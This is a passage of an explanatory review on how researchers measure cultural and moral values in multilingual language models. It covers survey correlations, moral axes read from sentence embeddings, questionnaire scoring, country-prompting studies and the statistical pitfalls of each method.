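Seven of the 153 correlations are counted as significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about eight. Two of the seven are negative. Three have an absolute value of 0.55, just short of the exact threshold of 0.560, so applying that threshold would leave four. The largest, 0.73, would be significant at the 1 percent level, but chance would produce one or two such results in 153 tests.

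The comparison of seven with eight is only rough, because the 153 tests are not independent. They all use the same 13 countries, the models share training text, and the main score is calculated from the two one-word scores. A chance ordering of the countries can therefore produce several significant results at once, or none. The count does not prove that every correlation is zero, but it gives no reason to think a better scoring method would have revealed a match.

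The one-word results also suggest something about what these scores measure. If people in a country report that crime is frequent, and a model has learned this, "frequent" should be more probable in their language and "infrequent" less probable. The two words should then correlate with the survey in opposite directions, but in 26 of the 33 WVS comparisons they correlate in the same direction. For XLM-R the two correlations are often almost equal, such as 0.36 and 0.37 on religious values or 0.21 and 0.21 on happiness.

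Apparently both words tend to be more probable in some languages and less probable in others, whatever the question. Word frequency or the splitting of words into fragments could cause this, but not an attitude. The main scoring subtracts one log-probability from the other, which removes the part that the two words share. That makes it the most trustworthy of the three scorings, and it has no significant results.

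The four significant Hofstede correlations are harder to attribute to chance. All are positive, and all come from the scoring with only the opposite word, where chance would produce about one significant correlation among 18. This scoring also fits Hofstede's formulas better, since a high log-probability for "unimportant" matches a high number on the survey form. On masculinity, mBERT reaches 0.73 and XLM 0.55. But XLM-R gets only 0.02 on the same dimension, and a search through six sets of results has a good chance of turning up a cluster somewhere. Testing whether this one is more than chance would require a new set of countries.

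### Three correlations under one name

Papers on this subject report at least three different correlations as agreement between a model and a survey. The survey results form a grid with one row per country and one column per question, and the model's answers form a second grid of the same shape.

- A cross-country correlation compares one column with the same column in the other grid. It measures whether the model puts countries in the right order on one question.
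- A profile correlation compares one row with the same row. It measures whether the model puts the questions in the right order for one country.
- A pooled correlation compares all the cells at once.

Personality psychologists have dealt with the same choice for decades. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (Allik, Borkenau and colleagues, 2015) compared 4,115 people's ratings of their own personalities with ratings by someone who knew each of them well. Agreement can mean that the two ratings put people in the same order on a trait, or that they put the traits in the same order for a person. A stranger could do fairly well on the second measure by describing the average person, because most people resemble the average to some degree. Psychologists call this part of the agreement normative and the part specific to the person distinctive. When Allik and colleagues removed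 the normative part by standardising the scores, the average agreement was the same on both measures.

The correlations discussed so far in this section are across countries. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) instead uses "cultural alignment" to mean a profile correlation, which is a Spearman correlation between a model's value scores and those of one population at a time.

### Pakistan at 0.99 and Turkey at −0.86

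Arora and colleagues report profile correlations in an appendix, and some look very strong. XLM-R's scores in Urdu correlate at 0.99 with Hofstede's scores for Pakistan, and its scores in Turkish correlate at −0.86 with the WVS results for Turkey.

The Hofstede profile has only six points and the WVS profile 11. For an observed correlation of 0.5, Fisher's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.52 to 0.93 for the Hofstede profile and −0.14 to 0.85 for the WVS profile. Moving one dimension from the top of a six-item ranking to the bottom lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.14, and one awkward translation may be enough to move a dimension that far.

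The correlations vary as much as one would expect from so few points. For XLM-R, Pakistan's correlation is 0.99 with Hofstede's scores but 0.23 with the WVS. Romania's is 0.93 for mBERT and −0.26 for XLM on the same six Hofstede dimensions. The paper marks eight of the 78 profile correlations as significant, where chance would give about four. Only five of the eight exceed the exact significance thresholds, which are 0.886 for six points and 0.618 for 11.

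A correlation of 0.99 from six points means the two orders are identical apart from a tie. But most of this order also appears in the average over all 13 languages, where XLM-R's scores are highest on power distance (35) and uncertainty avoidance (26) and lowest on indulgence (−41). This average profile alone would correlate at about 0.8 with Pakistan's survey scores, so most of the agreement is what the psychologists call normative rather than specific to Urdu.

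Profile correlations with Hofstede's scores are also flawed because they compare dimensions within one country, which makes them depend on the constants at the end of his formulas. Those constants don't affect comparisons between countries. Adding 100 to every country's indulgence score, for example, would lift indulgence from last place to third in XLM-R's Pakistani profile and cut the correlation from 0.99 to about 0.6.

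Turkey's correlations are negative for all three models on both surveys. A more likely explanation than the models having learned Turkish priorities in reverse is that all three received the same Turkish sentences, and that some of the answer words in them were unusually rare or common.

### A high correlation without any knowledge of the difference

Pooling the countries and questions gives many more data points, but the correlation can be high even if a model's answers don't differ between countries. In an invented example, people in two countries rate how acceptable three things are, from −1 (never) to 1 (always), and a model gives the same answers for both.

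| Topic | People in country A | People in country B | Model, for A and for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Divorce | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gambling | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Pooled studies often use the Pearson correlation, which works with the ratings themselves instead of their ranks. The average of the six human ratings is −0.217 and that of the six model answers is −0.2. For each of the six pairs, one takes the human rating's distance from its average and the model answer's distance from its average, and multiplies them. These products add up to 1.14. The squared distances add up to 1.408 for the people and 1.08 for the model, so

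r = 1.14 / √(1.408 × 1.08) ≈ 0.92

The correlation is high because people in both countries condemn theft and so does the model. On divorce, where the countries disagree, the model gives the same mild approval for both. The profile correlations are also high, at 0.95 for A and 0.92 for B, even though the model misses this disagreement. A cross-country correlation reveals the problem because it is undefined when the model's answers are the same for every country.

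The remedy is to subtract each topic's average across the countries before correlating. On divorce, the people's ratings become 0.3 for A and −0.3 for B, while the model's answers become 0 for both. The model's answers on every other topic also become 0, so they have no variation left to correlate with the people's ratings.

Real models come close to this example. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports an experiment in which models answered survey questions for 14 Arabic-speaking countries. When the questions were in Arabic, 66.5 percent of them got the same answer for all 14 countries.

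Pooling also makes a result look more certain than it is. Thirteen countries and 238 questions make 3,094 data points, and with that many independent points a correlation of 0.04 would be significant. But answers to the same question tend to be similar, and so do answers from the same country. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, warn that treating such data as independent often leads to wrong conclusions. They describe a method that measures only the association within each unit. With questions as the units, it would measure how well a model tracks differences between countries, averaged over all questions.

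Measures other than correlations can have the same weakness. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies in an overview, and only one of them compares models with people by a correlation. Others count matching answers or measure the average distance between a model's answers and a population's. In the paper's own experiment, one setup of a Mistral model had an average squared distance of 0.022 from the American WVS answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between Germany and Iran was 0.069, so the model's answers looked quite close to the American ones.

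Libovický then compared how answers to different questions are related. People who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home, and a model that imitates a population should reproduce such links across its repeated answers. On this measure, the distance between the Mistral model and the Americans was 1.62, while the largest distance between two human populations, those of the United States and Iran, was 0.95.

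## Moral scores read from sentence representations in five languages

Fill-in-the-blank scores depend partly on how common the answer words are, so a method that doesn't use word probabilities is a useful check on the 2022 result. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) used sentence representations, the vectors of several hundred numbers that a network computes for whole sentences. They knew of the weak correlations that Arora and colleagues had found, and they thought output probabilities reflected moral values poorly. They tested XLM-R in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese and compared it with a single-language model for each.

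### An axis from bad to good

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, had developed the method for BERT in English. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. If a set of sentences differs mainly in how good or bad the described conduct is, the direction in which their vectors vary most may therefore be a moral one. The method has five steps:

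1. Choose 54 verbs, from "murder" and "destroy" through neutral ones such as "go" to "smile" and "compliment".
2. Put each verb into ten template questions, such as "Should I ...?" and "Is it okay to ...?"
3. Compute a vector for each question and average the ten vectors for each verb.
4. Find the direction along which the 54 averages are most spread out. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
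5. Score any new phrase by its position along this direction, and rescale so that −1 is very bad and 1 is very good.

A phrase's position is the sum of each number in its vector times the matching number in the direction. In a made-up example with two numbers per vector, the direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the phrase's vector is (0.5, 0.2), so the position is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. If the phrase farthest from zero has a position of −1.3, the rescaled score is 0.52/1.3 = 0.4.

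Researchers don't tell the model which verbs are good, but their choice of verbs affects the results. With the 54 chosen verbs, the first component accounted for 25.64 percent of the variation between BERT's vectors. With random sets of verbs, the figure fell to about 15 percent, and the scores correlated moderately with human ratings or not at all. Researchers can therefore find the axis in BERT if they supply clear examples of good and bad conduct.

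For the human ratings, 234 people recruited online answered yes or no to 117 questions about actions such as eating meat. Schramowski and colleagues rescaled the share of yes answers to run from −1 to 1, and BERT's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with these ratings. BERT gave "killing people" −1.0 and "killing time" 0.4, so the score depends on more than the verb. It gave "eating meat" −0.6, far below the raters' 0.8.

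### From one language to five

Hämmerl and colleagues machine-translated the verbs and questions, found a separate axis for each model and language, and correlated the scores with the same human ratings.

| Model and type of sentence vector | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, averaged word vectors | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.62 |
| XLM-R, averaged word vectors | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
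| Single-language models, averaged word vectors | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language models after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The simplest way to get a sentence vector is to average the vectors of its words, but this mostly failed. The poor results also differed between papers. *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?*, a short early report by Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), gives −0.15 for XLM-R in English and −0.11 for mBERT in Czech, while the later paper gives −0.30 and 0.12.

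Sentence training changed the results. It uses pairs of sentences in which the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and adjusts the network until the vectors reflect the meaning of whole sentences. Hämmerl and colleagues trained each single-language model on a collection of 433,000 English pairs translated into its language, and trained XLM-R on all five versions.

This step complicates the comparison because the Chinese and Czech models learned to represent sentences from translated English text, which may have influenced their moral axes. The extra training could have made existing moral associations easier to read, or added new ones. Hämmerl and colleagues repeated their later questionnaire test without sentence training and got incoherent results, which is compatible with both explanations.

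### Agreement on murder and greetings

The correlations of 0.74 to 0.86 are profile correlations, so they do not by themselves show an improvement on the near-zero averages of the 2022 study. A model can get a high profile correlation by placing killing near one end of the moral scale and greeting a friend near the other, even if it has learned nothing about how countries differ.

The test was also poorly suited to finding such differences. Hämmerl and colleagues point out that Schramowski and colleagues hadn't chosen their items to show differences between cultures. All five languages share one set of human ratings, and almost half of the raters lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. Four lived in Germany and none in China, Czechia or an Arab country. If XLM-R had learned specifically Chinese attitudes, they would have appeared only as errors in this comparison.

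Within XLM-R, the scores for different languages correlated at between 0.78 (Czech and Arabic) and 0.95 (German and English). The ten language pairs averaged 0.89 within XLM-R and 0.90 between the single-language models, so sharing a network did not make the languages more alike on average.

The average combines changes in both directions. German and Chinese were closer to English in XLM-R (0.95 and 0.94) than in their own models (0.89 and 0.91), which Hämmerl and colleagues read as possible interference from English. Czech and Arabic were further from each other in XLM-R (0.78) than in their own models (0.89). Of the five languages, these two had the least text in XLM-R's training data, 4.4 gigabytes for Czech and 5.4 for Arabic, while their single-language models were trained on 80 and 24 gigabytes.

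XLM-R probably represents Czech badly. The Czech-only model agrees better with the human ratings, 0.81 against 0.74, although this gap is small for a test with at most 117 items. The Arabic result is harder to explain. The Arabic-only model was trained on over four times as much Arabic text as XLM-R and still reached only 0.76, so scarce data may not be the only reason for the low agreement. Hämmerl and colleagues leave open whether attitudes really differ, which ratings from Arabic speakers might have settled.

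### Training on parallel sentences

Other researchers had already released a second version of XLM-R, trained on sentences paired with their translations. This training moves the vectors of each pair closer together. In this version, the moral scores in the five languages correlated with one another at 0.96 to 0.98.

Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that parallel training more or less removes cultural differences from the model, but the human ratings suggest that some of those differences were mistakes. The parallel-trained version scored 0.85 in Czech and 0.82 in Arabic, compared with 0.74 and 0.77 without parallel training. In Chinese it did worse, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.86. Training that makes Czech vectors resemble English ones will correct misread Czech words but also erase Czech attitudes, and these test items can't show how much of each happened.

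A later study of cultural knowledge, *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025), applied four methods of aligning languages to Google's Gemma 12B model. It tested the model in six languages on general knowledge and on questions whose right answer depends on the place the language suggests, such as the emergency telephone number. All four methods improved average accuracy on general knowledge, by up to 2.3 percentage points, but lowered it on the local questions, by up to 3.4 points. The drop is in the direction Hämmerl and colleagues feared, though these are questions of fact, and attitudes might behave differently.

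### Poison scored as a present

To find out what caused the differences, Hämmerl and colleagues scored film and television subtitles in German and Czech alongside their English versions. Many of the largest gaps in score came from bad or misaligned translations, so they filtered these out. They then read the 500 sentence pairs with the largest remaining gaps for each combination of models.

| Sentence | English version | Single-language model | XLM-R | XLM-R on the English version |
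|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pures Gift. | Pure poison. | −0.61 | 0.65 | −0.69 |
| Ich erwürg dich! | I'll strangle you! | −0.41 | 0.90 | −0.62 |
| Jste vrah! | You're a murderer! | −0.97 | 0.38 | −0.77 |
| To je opravdu štědré. | It's very generous. | 0.50 | −0.46 | 1.00 |
| Otrávils nás. | You poisoned us. | 0.37 | −0.62 | −0.63 |
| Verräter wie Sie! | Traitors like you! | −0.56 | −0.39 | 0.72 |

Some of XLM-R's moral scores are mistakes that don't reflect cultural values. It scored poison positively in German, probably because the German word, "Gift", is spelled like the English word for a present and the model uses one vocabulary for all its languages. The score for the Czech word "vrah" (murderer) may have a similar cause, since the word resembles a transliteration of the Russian word for a doctor. Other mistakes have no obvious cause, such as the very positive scores XLM-R gave to any sentence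 with the Czech word for a crowbar.

The single-language models provide a control that the fill-in-the-blank study lacked. If XLM-R scores a German sentence as good but a model trained only on German scores it as bad, German culture is a poor explanation for XLM-R's score. The control isn't perfect, since the Czech model scored "You poisoned us" as good. The English scores had errors too, apparently because "like you" sounds friendly even after "traitors", but Hämmerl and colleagues found more such problems in the other languages.

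The examples come only from the most extreme pairs, so they show what kind of error occurs but not how often. They also don't prove that the same words distorted XLM-R's results in Arora and colleagues' survey probes. They do show that a single word can cause a large, repeatable difference between two languages.

Translation could instead explain such gaps, though good modern translation seems to preserve most moral content. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, used Claude Sonnet to translate about 50,000 English social media posts, already labelled for moral content, into Polish. Classifiers recognised that content almost as well in Polish. Their chance of ranking a post with a given label above one without it typically fell by one or two percentage points. The study covers one language and a much newer translation system than those of 2022, so it can't rule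 out translation effects in the older studies.

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The subtitles had no human answers to compare with, so Hämmerl and colleagues used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Psychologists use it to measure how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with six questions for each. It also includes two questions to identify respondents who aren't paying attention.

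The researchers had to reword much of the questionnaire. Its first half asks how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, is to a person's moral judgement. They shortened this example to "Someone suffered emotionally" and reversed the sign of the score, because they counted a negative score for suffering as support for care. They also removed negations, which the models handled poorly. "It can never be right to kill a human being" became "It can be right to kill a human being", again with the sign reversed.

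The researchers reworded more statements after seeing that their scores had the opposite sign from what they expected. Such changes, which the researchers call a kind of prompt engineering, should make the models look more human. Even so, no model reproduced the human pattern of any country, including the order of importance of the five foundations. The models also failed one of the attention checks, the statement "It is better to do good than to do bad." It should score close to the maximum, but its scores ranged from −0.55 to slightly positive.

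Averaging six questions doesn't protect against lexical errors. If one German statement scored 0.65 instead of −0.61, as with the sentence about poison, the average for its foundation would rise by 1.26/6 = 0.21, about a tenth of the scale. A reader could easily mistake this increase for a German attitude.

Another problem with the scoring is that people say how far they agree with a statement, whereas the axis places the statement between bad and good. One axis may also be too few for five foundations, since it captures at most what they have in common. In newer English-language experiments, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found separate directions for six foundations, with an average similarity of about 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports distinct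 directions.

The human data were also weak. The German, Czech, American and Chinese samples came mostly from universities, with many highly educated and left-leaning respondents, and there was no Arabic sample. Within the three Western countries, differences between individuals or political camps seemed larger than differences between the countries. Better samples exist for some places. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses 1,282 members of a Norwegian web panel, in which highly educated adults are only slightly overrepresented. Such samples would make the human baseline more reliable, but they wouldn't make up for a model's failure on the attention check.

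### Newer models on the same ground

No published study appears to have repeated the five-language test of the moral axis on newer multilingual models. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) still lists transferring such directions between languages as future work. Other researchers have given a revised questionnaire directly to chat models, which can answer on the questionnaire's five-point scale. The revised version has 36 questions and splits fairness into equality and proportionality.

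*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to four models in eight languages, 100 times each. The answers varied with the language, which Aksoy takes as a sign that models adapt to linguistic and cultural context. No model fully matched the human answers, and the deviations were larger in Arabic and Japanese. All four models gave purity more weight in English, French, Spanish and Russian than in Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese.

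Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, point out that this last result is the opposite of what a cultural explanation would predict, because other research associates Western values with low purity ratings. They suggest a simpler explanation, that models reason less well in languages with less training data. In their experiment, 20 American and Chinese models answered in both English and Chinese, and all 20 resembled the 515 American respondents more than the 517 Chinese ones. Asking in a population's own language raised the models' similarity to that population by only 0.017, about a tenth of the gap between the two populations. But the average Chinese answers were also slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, so a country average is a doubtful target here too.

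Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, provide a test that doesn't favour English by design. Its current version covers 13 open-weight models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and one of its datasets contains moral dilemmas that speakers of each language judged themselves. On a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when every judgement matches, the results were:

| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
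|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

If a question in Hindi called up the values of Hindi speakers, Hindi should have done about as well as English. The gap could come from weak command of Hindi, or from understanding the dilemmas perfectly but judging them by American standards. Translated dilemmas help to separate these explanations, because a model with one set of standards and a good command of every language should judge a dilemma the same way in each. The judgements instead differed substantially between languages, and Farid and colleagues checked that the translations largely kept their meaning. Uneven ability is therefore likely part of the explanation, though borrowed values may well play a part too.

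## Models told which country to answer for

Country prompting means naming a country in the question. It lets researchers ask in English, so a model's uneven command of other languages does not affect the results. A prompt like "In India, getting a divorce is ..." tests what a model has learned about India, including from foreigners who wrote about it. The method can also distinguish between countries that share a language, such as Mexico and Argentina.

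### English models and 55 countries

Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, tried this on models trained almost entirely on English text. They used average ratings of 19 moral topics in 55 countries from wave 7 of the WVS, and ratings of eight topics in 40 countries from a 2013 Pew Research Center survey. They then completed sentences about each topic and country with five pairs of opposite endings: always or never justifiable, morally good or bad, right or wrong, ethically right or wrong, and ethical or unethical.

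For GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, the score of a sentence is the average log-probability difference:

score = 1/5 × (sum of ln(p⁺ / p⁻) over the five pairs)

where p⁺ is the probability of the last word of the positive ending, given all the words before it, and p⁻ is the same for the negative ending. The formula suits the first pair badly, because both endings finish with "justifiable". It compares how readily that word follows "always" and "never", and ignores how likely the model was to choose "always" or "never" in the first place.

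Ramezani and Xu also gave GPT-3 the questions as multiple choice with three options. They pooled all topics and countries into one correlation for each survey, so a model that ranks the topics well but ignores the countries can still get a high correlation. They also ran the test without naming a country, which helps show how much naming one matters.

| Model | WVS, country named | WVS, no country | Pew, country named | Pew, no country |
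|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3, word probabilities | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3, multiple choice | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

Naming the country made little difference on the WVS. It raised GPT-3's correlation by at most 0.07 and slightly lowered GPT-2's. Most of the agreement must come from how the models rank the topics, so it is poor evidence that the models capture differences between countries.

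On the Pew survey, adding the country's name added between 0.16 and 0.31, which looks more like knowledge of countries. The survey was in GPT-3's training data, and the model could reproduce sentences from the survey's website, but the ratings it generated did not match the published ones. Adding a country's name also changes a sentence in ways unrelated to that country, so inserting the wrong name would be a better control. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), a study of simulated answers to the European Social Survey, argues that if models attach a particular expectation to each name, a wrong name should make the answers fit the respondents' real country less well.

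The wording of the sentence mattered more than the country it named. With "People in India believe ...", which is closer to what the researchers wanted to know, GPT-3's correlation with the WVS fell from 0.41 to 0.08, and GPT-2's fell from 0.21 to −0.07. GPT-3's correlation with the Pew survey was still 0.54.

The models' answers matched people's views more closely in rich Western countries than in other countries. GPT-3 overestimated how acceptable people in other countries find abortion, euthanasia and casual sex, and underestimated how acceptable people in the rich West find homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage. A model that gave every country roughly the same answer would make both errors. GPT-3 also overestimated how acceptable people outside the rich West find political violence and wife-beating. Ramezani and Xu warn that such errors could lead to stereotyped text about these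 countries.

### A replication with mixed signs

Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024), in *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, repeated the experiment with seven small models, two of them multilingual. They used both sentence forms with both surveys, giving four correlations per model. For the GPT-2 and multilingual Qwen2 models, 11 of the 16 correlations were negative. For OPT, an English model from Meta, some were positive and some negative.

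BLOOMZ, the other multilingual model, was the exception, with 0.25 and 0.29 on the WVS and 0.16 and 0.11 on the Pew survey. Papadopoulou and colleagues suggest that training in 46 languages exposed it to more moral contexts. But Qwen2, trained in 29 languages, did far worse, and BLOOMZ had also received extra training on following instructions, so its languages may not be the reason.

The results are also unstable. GPT-2 large's correlations were −0.03 with the WVS and −0.23 with the Pew survey, while Ramezani and Xu had found 0.21 and 0.47 using the same sentence form. For BLOOMZ, the sign of the correlation depended on the answer words. In WVS sentences beginning "People in ...", the pair "morally good" and "morally bad" gave −0.36, while "ethical" and "unethical" gave 0.30. If these results reflected an attitude towards, for example, divorce in Egypt, both word pairs should have detected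 it.

The human data may be part of the problem. Papadopoulou and colleagues replaced refusals, "don't know" and missing answers with 0 on a scale where 1 means "never justifiable". Countries where many people declined to answer will therefore look stricter than they are.

### Answers near the middle

Later researchers could ask chat models to take on a role instead of relying on the probabilities of single words. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) told ten models that their role was "an average person" from one of 20 countries and asked them the 24 VSM questions in 20 languages. The models' average scores for the 20 countries were close together, near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension.

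When answers cluster like this, the plain distance between a model and a survey is misleading. India had the smallest error of the 20 countries, but its survey scores happen to lie near the average of all countries, so a model could get close to them without knowing anything about India. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore introduced a deviation ratio:

deviation ratio = (distance of the country's survey scores from the average of all countries) / (distance of the model's scores from the country's survey scores)

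If a country lies 20 points from the average, the ratio is 2 when the model misses the country's value by 10 points and 0.8 when it misses by 25. The paper's text describes the numerator as the model's distance from the average, but the printed formula uses the country's distance.

Under the printed formula, a model that always gave the average of all countries would get a ratio of exactly 1, because the two distances would be equal. The ratio was 1.99 for the United States, 1.13 for Germany, 1.03 for Japan, and 1.02 for India and Spain. The other 15 countries were below 1, down to 0.59 for Bangladesh. If the published ratios follow the printed formula, the models did worse on these 15 than if they had always given that average. The constants in Hofstede's formulas may be part of the reason, since they can move a model's scores away from the survey's for every country at once. They could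 also have favoured the United States by chance. Both the American and the Chinese models came closer to the United States than to China.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* avoids this difficulty by using ratings directly. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies, most of them students, had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in each of ten situations (laughing at a funeral, for example). The researchers asked four recent models to estimate each society's average rating for all 150 combinations.

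For each combination, they measured the correlation between the model's estimates and the survey averages across societies. They also divided the spread of the estimates by the spread of the survey averages. A ratio below 1 means flattening, where the model places the societies closer together than the surveys do. If three societies have survey averages of −1, 0 and 1 and a model estimates −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.5 but the correlation is perfect.

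A model with relative spread k and correlation r has a squared error 1 + k² − 2kr times that of a constant guess that gives every society the true average, ignoring errors in the overall level. The last column applies this formula to the published averages, so it is approximate.

| Model | Relative spread (k) | Correlation (r) | Squared error relative to a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
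| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

Three of the four models were hardly better than a constant guess at predicting how societies differ. Sampling noise in the survey makes them look slightly worse than they are, and correcting for it raises the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

In the formula, the error for a given r is smallest when k equals r, so a forecaster whose estimates correlate at 0.27 with the truth should spread them about 27 percent as widely as the real ratings. GPT-5's estimates were flattened to 49 percent of the real spread, which is already wider than that. Stretching them to match the full spread of the real ratings would make them less accurate, because GPT-5's main problem is putting the societies in the wrong order.

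The models' order was much more accurate for some behaviours than others. All four models did fairly well on kissing and flirting, and poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often people objected to the behaviour as vulgar rather than inconsiderate or senseless. The researchers suggest that this is because people write more explicitly about differences over vulgarity.

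Errors were again smaller for richer and more developed societies. But these societies' ratings were less unusual and varied more between scenarios, and most of the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for these differences. Ramezani and Xu's better results for the rich West may have a similar cause.

Other evidence seems to contradict flattening. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models exaggerate the influence of group membership. Political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the simulated answers. On the WVS, two Claude models and a large Llama model overstated the influence of country for nearly all of the 32 combinations of question and country.

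Both findings can be true because they concern different quantities. Suppose the variance between country averages is 1 and the variance among people within a country is 9, so that country explains 10 percent of the total. A model that halves the distances between countries has a between-country variance of 0.25. If it also gives almost everyone in a country the same answer, with a within-country variance of 0.25, country explains 50 percent. The model then understates the differences between countries while exaggerating how alike people within each country are.

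### Four ways of naming a country

Telling a model to play a person from a particular country usually moves its answers closer to that country's. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) report in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* that, in a study by Tao and colleagues, this improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries in the later GPT versions. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) placed models on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. Models asked to answer as a "typical person" landed among the Catholic countries of Europe, and naming a country moved them only part of the way towards it.

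Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether it matters how the prompt mentions the country. They asked four models 101 WVS questions for 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic and Jordan or Spanish and Mexico. All four versions of the prompt were in the local language. One gave only the question. For Jordan, the other three added "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan" or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

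The baseline was the model's answer in English with no country named. For each question, the researchers measured the distance from this answer to the distribution of human answers, then subtracted the distance for the answer the model gave when told which country to answer for. A positive result is a gain, meaning the second answer was closer to the human answers. For questions with ordered options, the distance is the average number of steps the human answers would have to move to reach the model's answer, divided by the largest possible number of steps.

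| Model | Local language only | "I am from ..." | "Answer as if you are from ..." | "How do you think someone from ... would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction reduced GPT-5.4's distance from the survey by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Its answers moved by 0.261 on average for this gain of 0.073, so much of the movement brought them no closer to the survey. Gemini's gain was slightly larger, but only 79 percent of its responses to this prompt contained a usable answer.

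These gains look small partly because the distance cannot fall to zero when a model gives one answer and people disagree. If 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a population choose the four options of a question, the best single answer is the second option, and its distance is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.27. Wedgwood and colleagues don't report the lowest possible distance for their questions. If it is close to 0.27, GPT-5.4 had little room to improve.

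The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and smallest for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. Qwen's predictions for these last three were worse than its baseline answers. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models match the United States best, since a model whose default answers are already close to American ones can improve little when told to answer for an American.

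In the study of 90 societies, when the prompt didn't name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. The real American ratings were less close, ranking between 4th and 24th of the 90.

Three smaller models made for particular languages did no better than the large models for countries where those languages are spoken. The Arabic model Jais lost 0.022 when predicting answers for Arabic-speaking countries, while the four large models gained between 0.036 and 0.121. Airavata, a Hindi model, gained 0.031 for India, about the same as Claude but well below GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

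All four large models did best on religion. GPT-5.4 roughly recovered the order of the countries, with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco well above the world average in religiosity and China, Canada and Great Britain well below it. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict. GPT-5.4 predicted far too much trust for India and missed the high trust the WVS records in China.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, found a similar pattern with ten other models and ten countries. For each WVS question, they compared the consensus answer of a country's people with that of the models told to answer for it. On religious values, the two answers matched on all questions in countries with several large ethnic groups and on 80 percent in more ethnically uniform countries. On migration, they matched on only 25 percent and 65 percent, respectively. Even where the consensus answers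 on religion matched, the models agreed with each other more than people in these countries do.

The 2022 models showed no clear match with the survey on religion. The newer models are far larger and their prompts name the country, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the improvement.

### Training models on survey answers

One remedy for a model that knows too little about a country is to train it on survey answers. Ramezani and Xu trained GPT-2 on up to 100 answers for each topic and country, written as sentences like "A person in India believes divorce is not justifiable". The WVS correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.83 on combinations of topic and country that the model had not seen, from 0.23 to 0.76 for 11 countries left out of training, and from 0.29 to 0.51 for four unseen topics.

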